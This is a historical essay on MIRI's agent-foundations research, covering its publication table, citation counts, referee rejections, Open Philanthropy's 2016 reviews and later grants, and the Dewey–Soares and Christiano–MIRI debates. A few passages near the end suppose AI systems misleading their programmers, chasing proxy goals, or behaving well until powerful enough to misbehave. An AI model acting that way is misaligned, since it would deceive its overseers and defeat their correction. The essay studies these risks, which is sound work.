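Preprints do not need a referee's approval, and MIRI's technical reports needed only MIRI's. Open Philanthropy later commissioned reviews of some of these papers, but those reviews did not determine whether the papers were published.

### The best placements and the late ones

The strongest venues to publish MIRI's work in these years were the 2015 conference on Interactive Theorem Proving, with one paper, and the 2016 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), with two. All three papers had authors from outside the institute. Kumar, who co-wrote the theorem-proving paper, was at Cambridge. Jan Leike, first author of the UAI paper on the grain of truth problem, was at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to MIRI. The other UAI paper was by Orseau, of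 Google DeepMind, and Armstrong, who listed both the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI as affiliations. Peer review did not catch every mistake in the grain of truth paper, and in 2025 Leike, Taylor and other researchers corrected part of it.

Four of the nine conference papers appeared at the annual conference on Artificial General Intelligence, a small meeting for people who already took that subject seriously. People could easily miss papers presented there. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers believed that Fallenstein's idea of model polymorphism had never been through peer review, and Soares pointed out that it had appeared there in 2014.

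Some of MIRI's best placements were in journals and came after 2017, so anyone who judged its record that year missed them. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem in 2019, three years after the preprint. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which presents functional decision theory (FDT), appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* three years after Levinstein and Soares took an earlier version to a philosophers' workshop. MIRI also lists a paper by Vadim Kosoy and Alexander Appel as forthcoming in the *Journal of Applied Logics*.

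The table's three strongest placements up to 2017 are in bold. The last column gives each paper's status at the end of 2017, and the venue column also includes any later venues.

| Title | Authors | Venue | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence | Fallenstein, Soares | Artificial General Intelligence 2014 | Conference |
| **Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL** | Fallenstein, Kumar | Interactive Theorem Proving 2015 | Conference |
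| Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI | Fallenstein, Soares, Taylor | Artificial General Intelligence 2015 | Conference |
| Toward Idealized Decision Theory | Soares, Fallenstein | Artificial General Intelligence 2015 (abridged) | Conference |
| Reflective Oracles | Fallenstein, Taylor, Christiano | Logic, Rationality and Interaction 2015 (abridged) | Conference |
| Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test | Garrabrant and others | Artificial General Intelligence 2016 | Conference |
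| **A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem** | Leike, Taylor, Fallenstein | UAI 2016 | Conference |
| **Safely Interruptible Agents** | Orseau, Armstrong | UAI 2016 | Conference |
| A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience | Garrabrant and others | Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge 2017 | Conference |
| Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem | LaVictoire and others | AAAI 2014 | Workshop |
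| Corrigibility | Soares and others | AAAI 2015 | Workshop |
| Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI | Sotala | AAAI 2015 | Workshop |
| Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals | Benson-Tilsen, Soares | AAAI 2016 | Workshop |
| Defining Human Values for Value Learners | Sotala | AAAI 2016 | Workshop |
| Quantilizers | Taylor | AAAI 2016 | Workshop |
| The Value Learning Problem | Soares | IJCAI 2016; book chapter 2018 | Workshop |
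| Cheating Death in Damascus | Soares, Levinstein | Formal Epistemology Workshop 2017; *Journal of Philosophy* 2020 | Workshop |
| Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests | Soares, Fallenstein | *The Technological Singularity*, 2017 | Book chapter |
| Robust Cooperation on the Prisoner's Dilemma | Bárász and others | 2014 | Preprint |
| Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents | Critch | 2016; *Journal of Symbolic Logic* 2019 | Preprint |
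| Logical Induction | Garrabrant and others | 2016 | Preprint |
| Inductive Coherence | Garrabrant and others | 2016 | Preprint |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | Garrabrant, Soares, Taylor | 2016 | Preprint |
| Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators | Kosoy, Appel | 2016; *Journal of Applied Logics*, forthcoming | Preprint |
| Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning | Critch | 2017 | Preprint |
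| Forecasting Using Incomplete Models | Kosoy | 2017 | Preprint |
| Functional Decision Theory | Yudkowsky, Soares | 2017 | Preprint |
| Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework | Carey | 2017; AI, Ethics, and Society conference 2018 | Preprint |
| Distributions Allowing Tiling of Staged Subjective EU Maximizers | Yudkowsky | 2014 | MIRI report |
| Botworld 1.1 | Soares, Fallenstein | 2014 | MIRI report |
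| Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics | Christiano | 2014 | MIRI report |
| UDT with Known Search Order | Benson-Tilsen | 2014 | MIRI report |
| Tiling Agents in Causal Graphs | Soares | 2014 | MIRI report |
| Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic | Fallenstein | 2014 | MIRI working paper |
| "Loudness" | Fallenstein, Stiennon | 2014 | MIRI note |
| Questions of Reasoning under Logical Uncertainty | Soares, Fallenstein | 2015 | MIRI report |
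| Vingean Reflection | Fallenstein, Soares | 2015 | MIRI report |
| Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models | Soares | 2015 | MIRI report |
| An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research | LaVictoire | 2015 | MIRI report |
| Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems | Taylor and others | 2016 | MIRI report |
| Logical Induction (Abridged) | Garrabrant and others | 2016 | MIRI report |

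### Citations

The available citation counts are rough. In June 2026 SciSpace, an online index of research papers, listed 291 citations for Critch across 34 papers, 212 for Soares across 15, 194 for Garrabrant across 25 and 135 for Taylor across 13. It listed Fallenstein twice, under two spellings of the first name, with 93 and 56 citations. It included only 23 MIRI papers from 2014 to 2017, and its author totals seemed to include work done outside MIRI.

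Muehlhauser, who wrote none of the papers in the table, had 446 citations for four papers, and Yudkowsky had 759 for eight. Both had written introductions to AI risk that a much wider audience could follow, which probably explains most of the gap. The counts are too crude for ranking anyone, but they don't suggest that the mathematics attracted more academic attention than MIRI's earlier writing.

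### Rejections and cool reviews

The best-documented rejection is of "Functional Decision Theory". The paper had already been revised once when Schwarz refereed it. He recommended letting Yudkowsky and Soares revise it again, but the editors rejected the paper.

Schwarz disagreed with the theory but did not count that against the paper, since published arguments rarely convinced him. He asked whether it made a significant point, was clear, dealt properly with earlier work and supported its claims, and he thought it passed only the first test. For example, in some passages the agent is supposed to consider what would happen if it took an action, and in others what would happen if FDT recommended that action. Schwarz argued that on the first reading, FDT would be a form of causal decision theory, the view it was meant to replace.

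Schwarz also challenged a claim about representation theorems, which decision theorists often use to defend a rule by deriving it from simpler conditions on an agent's preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they could easily adapt an existing theorem for causal decision theory to FDT. Schwarz replied that FDT seemed to violate that theorem's first two conditions.

The *Journal of Philosophy* later accepted Levinstein and Soares's paper on the same theory, so the theory itself did not rule out publication. Their paper opens with new counterexamples to the two leading theories, which made it part of a debate philosophers already knew. Acceptance by one journal does not show that the field accepted the theory. In 2019, a few months before the paper came out, MacAskill wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that academic decision theorists did not take FDT very seriously.

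Less is known about some reviews that MIRI received from IJCAI, a major AI conference. Soares predicted that Open Philanthropy's reviews would resemble them. He expected most reviewers to find the paper well written and correct, but to doubt that the mathematics was hard and to wonder what problem it solved. He did not name the paper that IJCAI had reviewed or say whether it was accepted. The only IJCAI entry in the table is a workshop paper with almost no mathematics, so the reviews were probably of another paper, which never appeared at the conference.

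MIRI also said in October 2016 that it was submitting "Logical Induction" to a journal. Garrabrant and colleagues revised the preprint four times, most recently in December 2020, but MIRI lists no journal version. A journal may have rejected the paper, or they may have stopped trying after their 15-page conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, came out in 2017.

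### Was the record too slender?

Gregory Lewis raised the question of publication after MIRI's public question-and-answer session in October 2016. He had complained four and a half years earlier about the institute's lack of tangible results, and was more disappointed now that it spent about $2 million a year. He called its publication record "fairly slender". He found the recent UAI papers heartening, but noted that one was by Armstrong, whom he understood to be supported mainly by the Future of Humanity Institute.

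Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, replied that a nonprofit could do useful work that universities and companies had little incentive to do. He argued that if MIRI recreated the academic pressure to publish, it might as well move to a university. He said MIRI did plan to publish more at leading conferences such as UAI, and he thought "Logical Induction" was useful in itself and likely to lead to academic collaborations. He said that of the papers MIRI had sent to Open Philanthropy, only the grain of truth paper was written with academic publication in mind.

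Soares added that MIRI deliberately chose topics that did not suit academia or industry. In his comments on Open Philanthropy's reviews, he had explained that some deep problems might be fairly easy but unsuited to the usual methods of computer science. He described MIRI's best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches".

Lewis had reason to call the record slender. By the time he wrote, MIRI had published eight conference papers in almost three years, four of them at the small conference on general AI. Its budget for 2014 and its spending in 2015 and 2016 came to about $4.3 million, or more than half a million dollars per conference paper. That money also paid for workshops, management and unreviewed research, so the papers themselves cost less. But a university group with similar funding would normally have published more at the main conferences. Lewis was also right about Armstrong,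 and could have added that both UAI papers had first authors from outside MIRI.

Bensinger's defence fits MIRI's 13 self-published reports and notes, but it fits the rest less well, because MIRI took 17 of the 41 papers to conferences or workshops and revised several to suit those venues. Soares also told supporters in 2015 that he would measure success partly by papers and conferences. In the forum exchange, he picked out the grain of truth paper and Critch's work on Löb's theorem as technically impressive. UAI had already accepted the first, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* later published the second, so he seems to have judged well what academic referees would like.

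Soares's claim about subfields is partly right. Some of the work did fit existing fields, since specialists in theorem proving, uncertainty, logic and philosophy all accepted parts of it. But the papers were scattered across these fields, so few specialists would have come across more than one or two. The long papers on logical uncertainty, which MIRI considered among its most important, mostly remained preprints. Publication records alone can't establish whether this was because they suited no field, as Soares thought, or because referees did not find them strong enough.

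Lewis replied that even if MIRI had unusual insights, it would probably need good papers and the respect of other researchers for those insights to have any effect. Soares thought MIRI could instead spread its ideas by first persuading a small group of researchers, who would then help produce the courses and textbooks that others needed. He also reported that MIRI's decision theory had interested professionals at a conference in Cambridge in 2015, and an academic from outside that field had heard the same.

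Soares's position differed markedly from Muehlhauser's in 2013. Muehlhauser had argued for mathematics partly because academics could take it up more easily than strategic research. None of the technical papers appeared in a journal in 2014, but MIRI's list for that year has four non-technical articles in journals and magazines. One of them, written with researchers at Oxford, was about past predictions of AI.

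## What did Open Philanthropy's review find?

In 2016, Open Philanthropy needed to judge MIRI's research to decide how much money to give. MIRI's publication record could not show whether its unreviewed papers were good, so Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of MIRI's recent work, asked MIRI to predict the results, and published much of what it received.

### Five results and twelve reviewers

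MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy:

- the theorem-prover paper by Fallenstein and Kumar
- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy
- "Inductive Coherence"
- the paper on online learning with unbounded delays
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

All five belonged to highly reliable agent design, the largest part of the agent foundations agenda. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano might have helped produce, since he was now one of its technical advisers.

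The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. Each of the written results had reviews from two of the four. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all anonymous, wrote outside reviews. The theorem-prover paper had one outside review, because suitable reviewers were very hard to find, and the other three papers had two each. Logical induction had none, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, saw a presentation of it and wrote reviews.

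Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda might make AI safer. Finally, the advisers met for a day with Dewey, Nick Beckstead (who led the investigation), and Holden Karnofsky, who had criticized the institute in 2012 and was now Open Philanthropy's executive director.

The advisers knew the subject well but were not neutral. All four had just published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so they had their own list of priorities. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued with MIRI about its strategy in 2013. Christiano had worked with MIRI and tended to be the most optimistic about its research. Beckstead asked the outside reviewers only about technical matters, such as how new and difficult the results were, and left the question of AI risk to the advisers.

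### Praise for the theorem prover

Open Philanthropy's published reviews cover the three finished papers. The outside reviewer of the theorem-prover paper found it exceptionally well written and called it an important milestone. Specialists already knew that large cardinals could help a system reason about its own proofs. The reviewer credited Fallenstein and Kumar with seeing the connection to software that updates itself, and with the first working implementation in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, but that one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year.

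Both advisers who reviewed the paper doubted that it addressed a real danger. One thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected AI systems to rely on heuristics. The other considered it about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed.

### "Inductive Coherence"

The first outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" thought it was clear and apparently correct, but could not see why its conditions were the right ones. One condition concerns endless sequences in which each statement implies the next, and the reviewer asked why anyone should care about those. Someone who has to act soon also needs to know how close the current probability is to its final value, but the reviewer strongly suspected that no program could determine this. MIRI's paper on logical induction later proved a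 similar limit.

After a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers, this reviewer described the researchers as "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but said to take this with a huge grain of salt. The reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area.

The second outside reviewer was not very impressed either, and wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm did better than earlier ones. Soares agreed that the paper lacked them and supplied one involving Peano arithmetic, which has infinitely many axioms. Solomonoff induction and Demski's 2012 method in effect treat the axioms as independent guesses, so they assign zero probability to all of them being true. Neither method can then take the axioms as given and reason from them, whereas the new algorithm can.

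This reviewer also thought the paper was meant to give a very distant digit of pi a 10% chance of being a 7, but learning such frequencies was the aim of the online-learning paper. This expert apparently attributed the aims of both papers to one of them, which supports MIRI's view that the papers were hard to judge separately.

One adviser found "Inductive Coherence" much better written than the average conference submission, but doubted its value for safety. The adviser cared more about whether a particular system behaved reasonably than about what a system would do after unlimited thinking, and considered double Q-learning a better example of useful research. Double Q-learning corrects the tendency of ordinary Q-learning to overestimate how well it will do. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI.

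### A gap in a proof

The online-learning paper had the worst reception. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proof of its main theorem and wrote that the argument as it stood did not establish the result, though it could probably be repaired with considerable effort. The proof compares forecasters on a series of predictions and requires that, at each step, the next outcome be unpredictable from the record so far. But the paper defined that record using the length of the whole series, which depends on later outcomes, so the record might contain information about them. The reviewer also objected that the paper claimed without proof that the steps form a Markov chain, in which each step depends on the past only through the step before it, and that it applied an inequality for fixed numbers to a random quantity.

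Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", but he did not mention the objection about the inequality in his reply. Jessica Taylor wrote a note confirming that the record depends only on earlier observations and that the steps do form a Markov chain. Garrabrant and colleagues revised the preprint on 7 September 2016. The reviewer had found that the argument was badly incomplete, but had not shown that the theorem was false.

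The same reviewer asked why the paper had not used a standard method, which averages the forecasters' predictions and gives more weight to forecasters with smaller losses. Soares answered that this method fails on the paper's coin example. After a long run of predictions about a single coin that lands heads, the forecaster who always says "heads" is far ahead, so the average follows that forecaster on the next coin too. This answers the technical question, but the reviewer also made the broader complaint that it seemed almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the problem was how to reason with too little.

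The other outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The first had estimated that it would take an expert a couple of weeks, and that writing a correct proof would take a month or two. One reviewer knew of no other paper on unbounded delays, while the other cited two whose results already covered some such cases. Soares agreed with almost everything in the harsher review. He didn't find either this paper or "Inductive Coherence" compelling on its own, and thought the interesting discovery was how hard they were to combine.

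### The graduate-student comparison

Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews, which Open Philanthropy did not publish. The reviewers found the reviewed work as a whole technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of the theorem-prover paper. Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' discussion by comparing all of it to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

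They generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Some thought versions of the research could still be very valuable if pursued effectively. Open Philanthropy called its own low estimate of the agenda's potential particularly tentative.

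Owen Cotton-Barratt, who donated to MIRI that year, thought the student comparison was unfair unless it meant one of the most talented doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford. He argued that giving a new field its first precise problems takes longer than filling in the details of an established one. Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had also considered such work, and quoted their doubts about whether MIRI's definitions suited its problems. The published reviews support Steinhardt, since the first reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" mostly criticised the definitions and hardly discussed the difficulty of the theorems. But the student comparison covered a small selection of results, and the selection favoured new staff, so it does not measure everything MIRI had achieved.

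### Soares's forecasts

Beckstead had asked Soares to predict the reviews before the papers went out. The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with the results:

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Competent, but neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| Online learning | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both thought it achieved little, and one found gaps in the proof |
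| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Theorem prover | 25% | 65% | 10% | Strong praise from the only outside reviewer |
| Grain of truth problem | – | – | 40% or more | Not part of the review |

Soares expected worse from the advisers' opinions on AI risk. He put the chance of a bad verdict at 55% for the theorem-prover paper and 45% for "Inductive Coherence".

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it described the reviews as "generally negative" but mostly in line with these forecasts. That is a fair description of the reviewers' reasons. Soares had predicted, for example, that specialists would ask why the online-learning paper did not use the field's usual simplifications. But he had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. He had given the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good outside review, because he expected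 most readers not to understand it and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorem.

MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If so, an unenthusiastic review would be weak evidence against the work. But in the theorem-prover review, an outside expert immediately saw the value of a paper that barely mentions AI. That paper belonged to an established field, while the work on logical uncertainty had no comparable group of specialists. The warning may therefore have been right about some of MIRI's papers, but MIRI could not use it to dismiss every poor review.

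### Which papers should MIRI have sent?

In October 2016, Soares told Gregory Lewis, who had criticised MIRI's publication record, that the choice of papers resulted from a misunderstanding. By his account, he had sent Beckstead what MIRI considered its four most important results of 2015. One was the conflict between the approaches of "Inductive Coherence" and the online-learning paper, which was interesting only if people read the two papers together, but reviewers received each one separately. Another was the work on reflective oracles and the grain of truth problem, which Open Philanthropy left out because it did not meet other criteria for the review.

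Soares had warned Beckstead that the two papers would probably not do well with outsiders. He meant that the papers revealed little about MIRI's output, and that even the advisers would need to talk to MIRI to see why the papers mattered. He thought Open Philanthropy had instead taken him to mean that the outside reviews would be uninformative but the advisers' reviews would still be useful.

Soares's forecasts, written before the reviews, support part of this account. In them he described the two papers as a single result and gave the grain of truth paper the best chance of praise. But he blamed himself for much of the confusion. He had let his early talks with Dewey focus on which specific failures the research would prevent, although MIRI mostly did not choose its problems that way. When Dewey wrote down his understanding partway through the process, Soares discovered that they had been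 misunderstanding each other on many points.

Lewis was not persuaded. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had spent so long on the agenda. He thought a simpler explanation was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or was not doing much good research. The misunderstanding could explain why two minor papers received so much attention, but not the advisers' doubts about the whole agenda, which did not depend on those papers alone.

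### Why $500,000?

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because it thought MIRI had made limited progress on an agenda with less potential than other research it could fund.

Open Philanthropy still preferred giving MIRI $500,000 to giving it nothing, for several reasons. Its own judgement of the research might be wrong, and if so, other funders were unlikely to support the work. MIRI took catastrophic accidents more seriously than most researchers did, and Open Philanthropy thought the field would benefit from some people concentrating on how standard methods could fail. MIRI might also improve, since most of its researchers were new and some were moving to machine learning.

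Other reasons for the grant had little to do with the research. MIRI had explained the alignment problem early and in detail, and the advisers and the grant's decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. It had also helped other organisations get started, including the Center for Applied Rationality. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for their time on the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for much more of their time.

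Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to be associated with it. Another concern was that MIRI's staff, apart from Taylor, had very little practical experience with machine learning.

Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year. It chose an amount similar to what it expected to give stronger academic researchers in the field, because it felt this would best signal its attitude. So the grant was a judgement about MIRI as a whole, and is weak evidence of how much Open Philanthropy valued the mathematics. That December, Dewey and Beckstead both included MIRI in a list of ten reasonably strong options for individual donors.

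### One review and $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy had said it would probably renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI in more depth after two. To keep funding MIRI after that, it would need a stronger and more easily judged case for the research, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit. In October 2017, before the two years were up, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

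The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and was highly regarded by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI's approach too strongly, because it had by then made several other AI safety grants.

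After weighing its advisers' opinions and arguments, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical about the value of the research. It now found a weaker claim more convincing, that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It added that it would not usually make a comparable grant to any lab because of one such review, but in this case it also gave weight to MIRI's history, MIRI's unusual perspective and the values the two organisations shared.

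The size of the grant reflected MIRI's budget more than a new assessment of its mathematics. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy usually avoids paying more than half of an organisation's costs, to keep the organisation from depending on it too heavily. It made the increase conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. The annual amount was below the $1.5 million Open Philanthropy had considered in 2016.

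The review covered logical induction, the result MIRI thought best, which no outsider had assessed in 2016. It also gave some support to MIRI's claim, made when the first grant was announced, that the two poorly received papers had led directly to something more significant. It showed that a leading machine learning researcher could find the work valuable, which nobody had been able to show before.

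But one reader's enthusiasm is weak evidence that the work is good, especially when a funder has been looking for it. If each qualified reader has a 10% chance of being excited by unimportant research, the chance that at least one of ten readers will be excited is about 65%. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction. The two outside reviewers of the online-learning paper had also disagreed widely about the same proof.

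Outsiders can check the earlier negative reviews but not the positive one. When someone later asked for the reviewer's reasoning, Open Philanthropy said it did not have permission to share it. The review probably justified continuing a small, unusual research programme, because that required only a modest chance of a large benefit. It was not enough to overturn the advisers' view that the research was unlikely to matter much for safety, which was a separate question from whether the theorem was good.

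In 2016, Lewis bet Carl Shulman, a former MIRI employee, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. Lewis lost the bet as a result of the decision, and Shulman asked him to give the winnings to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years and lists another of $7,703,750 in 2020. A committee set the amount of the 2019 grant by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

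## Was this the right research for making AI safe?

In July 2017, three months before Open Philanthropy made its $3.75 million grant, Daniel Dewey published an essay on whether highly reliable agent design would help make AI safe even if the research succeeded. The outside reviewers in 2016 had mostly judged individual papers rather than the whole line of research. Dewey thought the research probably would not help, but he still wanted someone to do it.

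### Dewey's estimates

Dewey had trouble putting MIRI's case into a form he could assess. His more detailed versions persuaded few of his colleagues and did not seem to capture what MIRI thought, so he settled on a simple one. Once some AI systems become capable enough, people will be unable to step in. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. They therefore need the kind of understanding that basic science provides. Dewey agreed with much of this, including MIRI's complaints about AIXI and causal decision theory, but doubted that MIRI's research would provide the understanding. He gave four rough figures:

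- **25%:** the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI systems.
- **20%:** the chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. This takes into account how few AI researchers supported the work.
- **10%:** the same chance once he allowed for other alignment research.
- **75%:** his confidence that teaching AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising.

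The figures are judgements, and one can't be derived from another by multiplying. The 75% is about which approach was the better bet, not whether it would succeed.

The 25% mostly reflects a lack of precedent. Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design an AI system or fix its faults. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were close to what MIRI wanted and had existed for years, so he would have expected someone to have used them by then. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI hoped for much more than inspiration. The theory might also describe real systems in unhelpful terms. One could perhaps call a neural network that predicts its next input a rough version of Solomonoff induction, but that wouldn't explain how the network works or when it will fail. Much of the 25% came from the possibility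 that advanced AI would be quite unlike the machine learning of 2017.

MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing could explain part of the lack of support. But Dewey noted that the 2016 reviewers had generally understood the papers. Researchers at Stuart Russell's centre had also taken up value specification and corrigibility, so MIRI's reputation had not kept them away from its other research problems.

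Dewey made an exception for decision theory. He was pretty sure that MIRI had taken a very significant step forward there, and he blamed social factors and poor communication for how few professional philosophers supported it. AI researchers might have been overlooking MIRI's other good work for the same reasons. Dewey answered that a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory thought well of it, and that he had no similar evidence for the rest of the research. This was a weak basis for the exception. He also relied on the absence of good objections, but Schwarz and MacAskill published objections within about two years. The enthusiastic review of logical induction in October 2017 gave Open Philanthropy one example of the evidence Dewey had found missing for the rest of the research.

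Dewey made the cut from 20% to 10% because of the rival approach, which he took mainly from Paul Christiano's writing. Most AI systems learn whatever internal method gets good results. Dewey wanted people to train the reasoning itself, by demonstrating how they reason or by approving and rejecting a system's steps. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It should also recognise unfamiliar situations, act cautiously in them and check with a person. Christiano argued that such a system would not need to understand perfectly what people want. Even a vague understanding would rule out killing the user, and a roughly right one would lead the system to ask for instructions and avoid manipulating people, so they could correct it over time.

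Dewey saw ways this could fail. Learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to align in a system far more capable than people, and hardly anyone had studied the question. Some of the problems MIRI worked on, such as logical uncertainty, might turn out to be essential after all. But if missing theory caused many unforeseen problems, he expected some of them to show up first in weaker systems, where researchers could learn from them. He accepted that weaker systems would not give this warning if a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to misbehave.

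He thought a 10% chance of significant help was enough to justify funding some of the research. Other funders were likely to neglect it, and MIRI could use more money straight away. He also thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's researchers only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than he was. But he valued safety grants largely because they brought capable people into the field, and this research attracted few. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing the idea, and was undecided about paying for it to grow.

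### Soares's reply

Soares, replying under the essay, called Dewey's version of the case a decent summary but changed the claim about minor mistakes. He was worried about early design choices that look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. The designers of the programming language C made a similarly small-looking choice in the early 1970s, when they marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the start. Programs that misjudge where the text ends can overwrite other data, and this is still a major source of security flaws. Soares did not think AI software had to be free of bugs or proved safe.

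He did not expect most serious flaws to end in catastrophe either. He thought that if a safety-conscious team's project failed, it would probably be because the team could not build general AI at all, or because it could easily see that its system was misaligned but could not fix it in reasonable time.

Soares also thought Dewey put too much weight on unforeseeable problems, because MIRI had specific failures in mind. A system might search out extreme solutions, pursue a measure that matches the intended goal only while the system is weak, or mislead its programmers because their false beliefs help it achieve its goal. MIRI expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many failures at once, including some nobody had predicted, and it did not assign each research problem to a particular failure. For example, any realistic system will have to reason about facts it has not observed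 and consequences it has not worked out. Soares thought developers who understood how it did this could better judge what its reasoning was aimed at.

He thought AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He saw a better precedent in Bayesian probability, which researchers use to justify and improve machine-learning methods.

Dewey found parts of this confusing, since he had understood that MIRI did not choose its problems by thinking about particular failures. The list of failures made MIRI's view of the danger easier to test, but the claim that theory would help with all of them in a general way was much harder to test. Soares gave no case in which one of MIRI's own results had explained or fixed a fault in a working system.

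### Principled or messy AI?

Dewey's preference for learning from people reflects an older disagreement between Christiano and MIRI. Jessica Taylor described it after many conversations with Christiano, Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein. Both sides agreed that very capable AI would be dangerous by default and that simple patches would not make it safe. They disagreed about whether to align whatever systems people build, however messy their internals, or to develop a new kind of system based on clear principles.

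MIRI's researchers wanted a method of reasoning as clear as a chess program's search through possible moves. A person can understand why such a program chooses its move, because it considers replies much as a careful player would. If an AI system approximated a method that clear, its designers could understand its choices in the same way. A neural network trained to predict mathematical facts has to handle logical uncertainty somehow, but its designers cannot learn how from its success alone.

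Christiano suspected that good reasoning resembles biology, with a few broad principles and a great deal of detail that simple rules cannot capture. Deep learning had succeeded by letting systems learn their own rules. He also doubted that safety researchers, a small part of the field, would invent a more effective kind of AI than everyone else. He therefore looked for a way to turn any capable system into an aligned one of about equal ability, so that developers would give up little by using the aligned version.

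Christiano alternated between proposing solutions and looking for a basic reason why none could work, since in his experience almost every technical problem has one or the other. In oversight, for example, people cannot check every decision a fast system makes, but if they checked only a small fraction, they could take a day to review a decision the system made in a second. Other AI systems could help with the checking, which might then let people oversee more capable systems. Christiano also doubted that anyone had to solve decision theory first. People may not have a settled decision theory themselves, and a system could still help them with what they want now.

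Taylor found both views at least somewhat compelling. She thought both sides needed to know how a system could learn rules from problems with quick answers and apply them correctly to problems where nobody can check the answer. Christiano also favoured theoretical work on this. Taylor was more optimistic about his approach than the alternatives, but saw why it might be harder: he had to align whatever system other people built, while MIRI needed only one good design. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory who commented on her account, was more pessimistic than either side. He expected aligned systems to take much more time and money to build than unaligned ones, for many small reasons that would not show up in a proof of impossibility.

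### Four arguments for the research

People also disagreed about what the research was supposed to achieve. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four arguments for it and collected the objections to each:

| Argument | What the research would provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, such as how a flawed decision procedure might fail | It might also make AI more capable |
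| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | Other research also clarifies concepts, and rough ideas may not be enough |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to design at least one AI system that people understand | No such theory may exist, or it may be impractical |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to forecast the behaviour of any AI system | The same, with a harder task |

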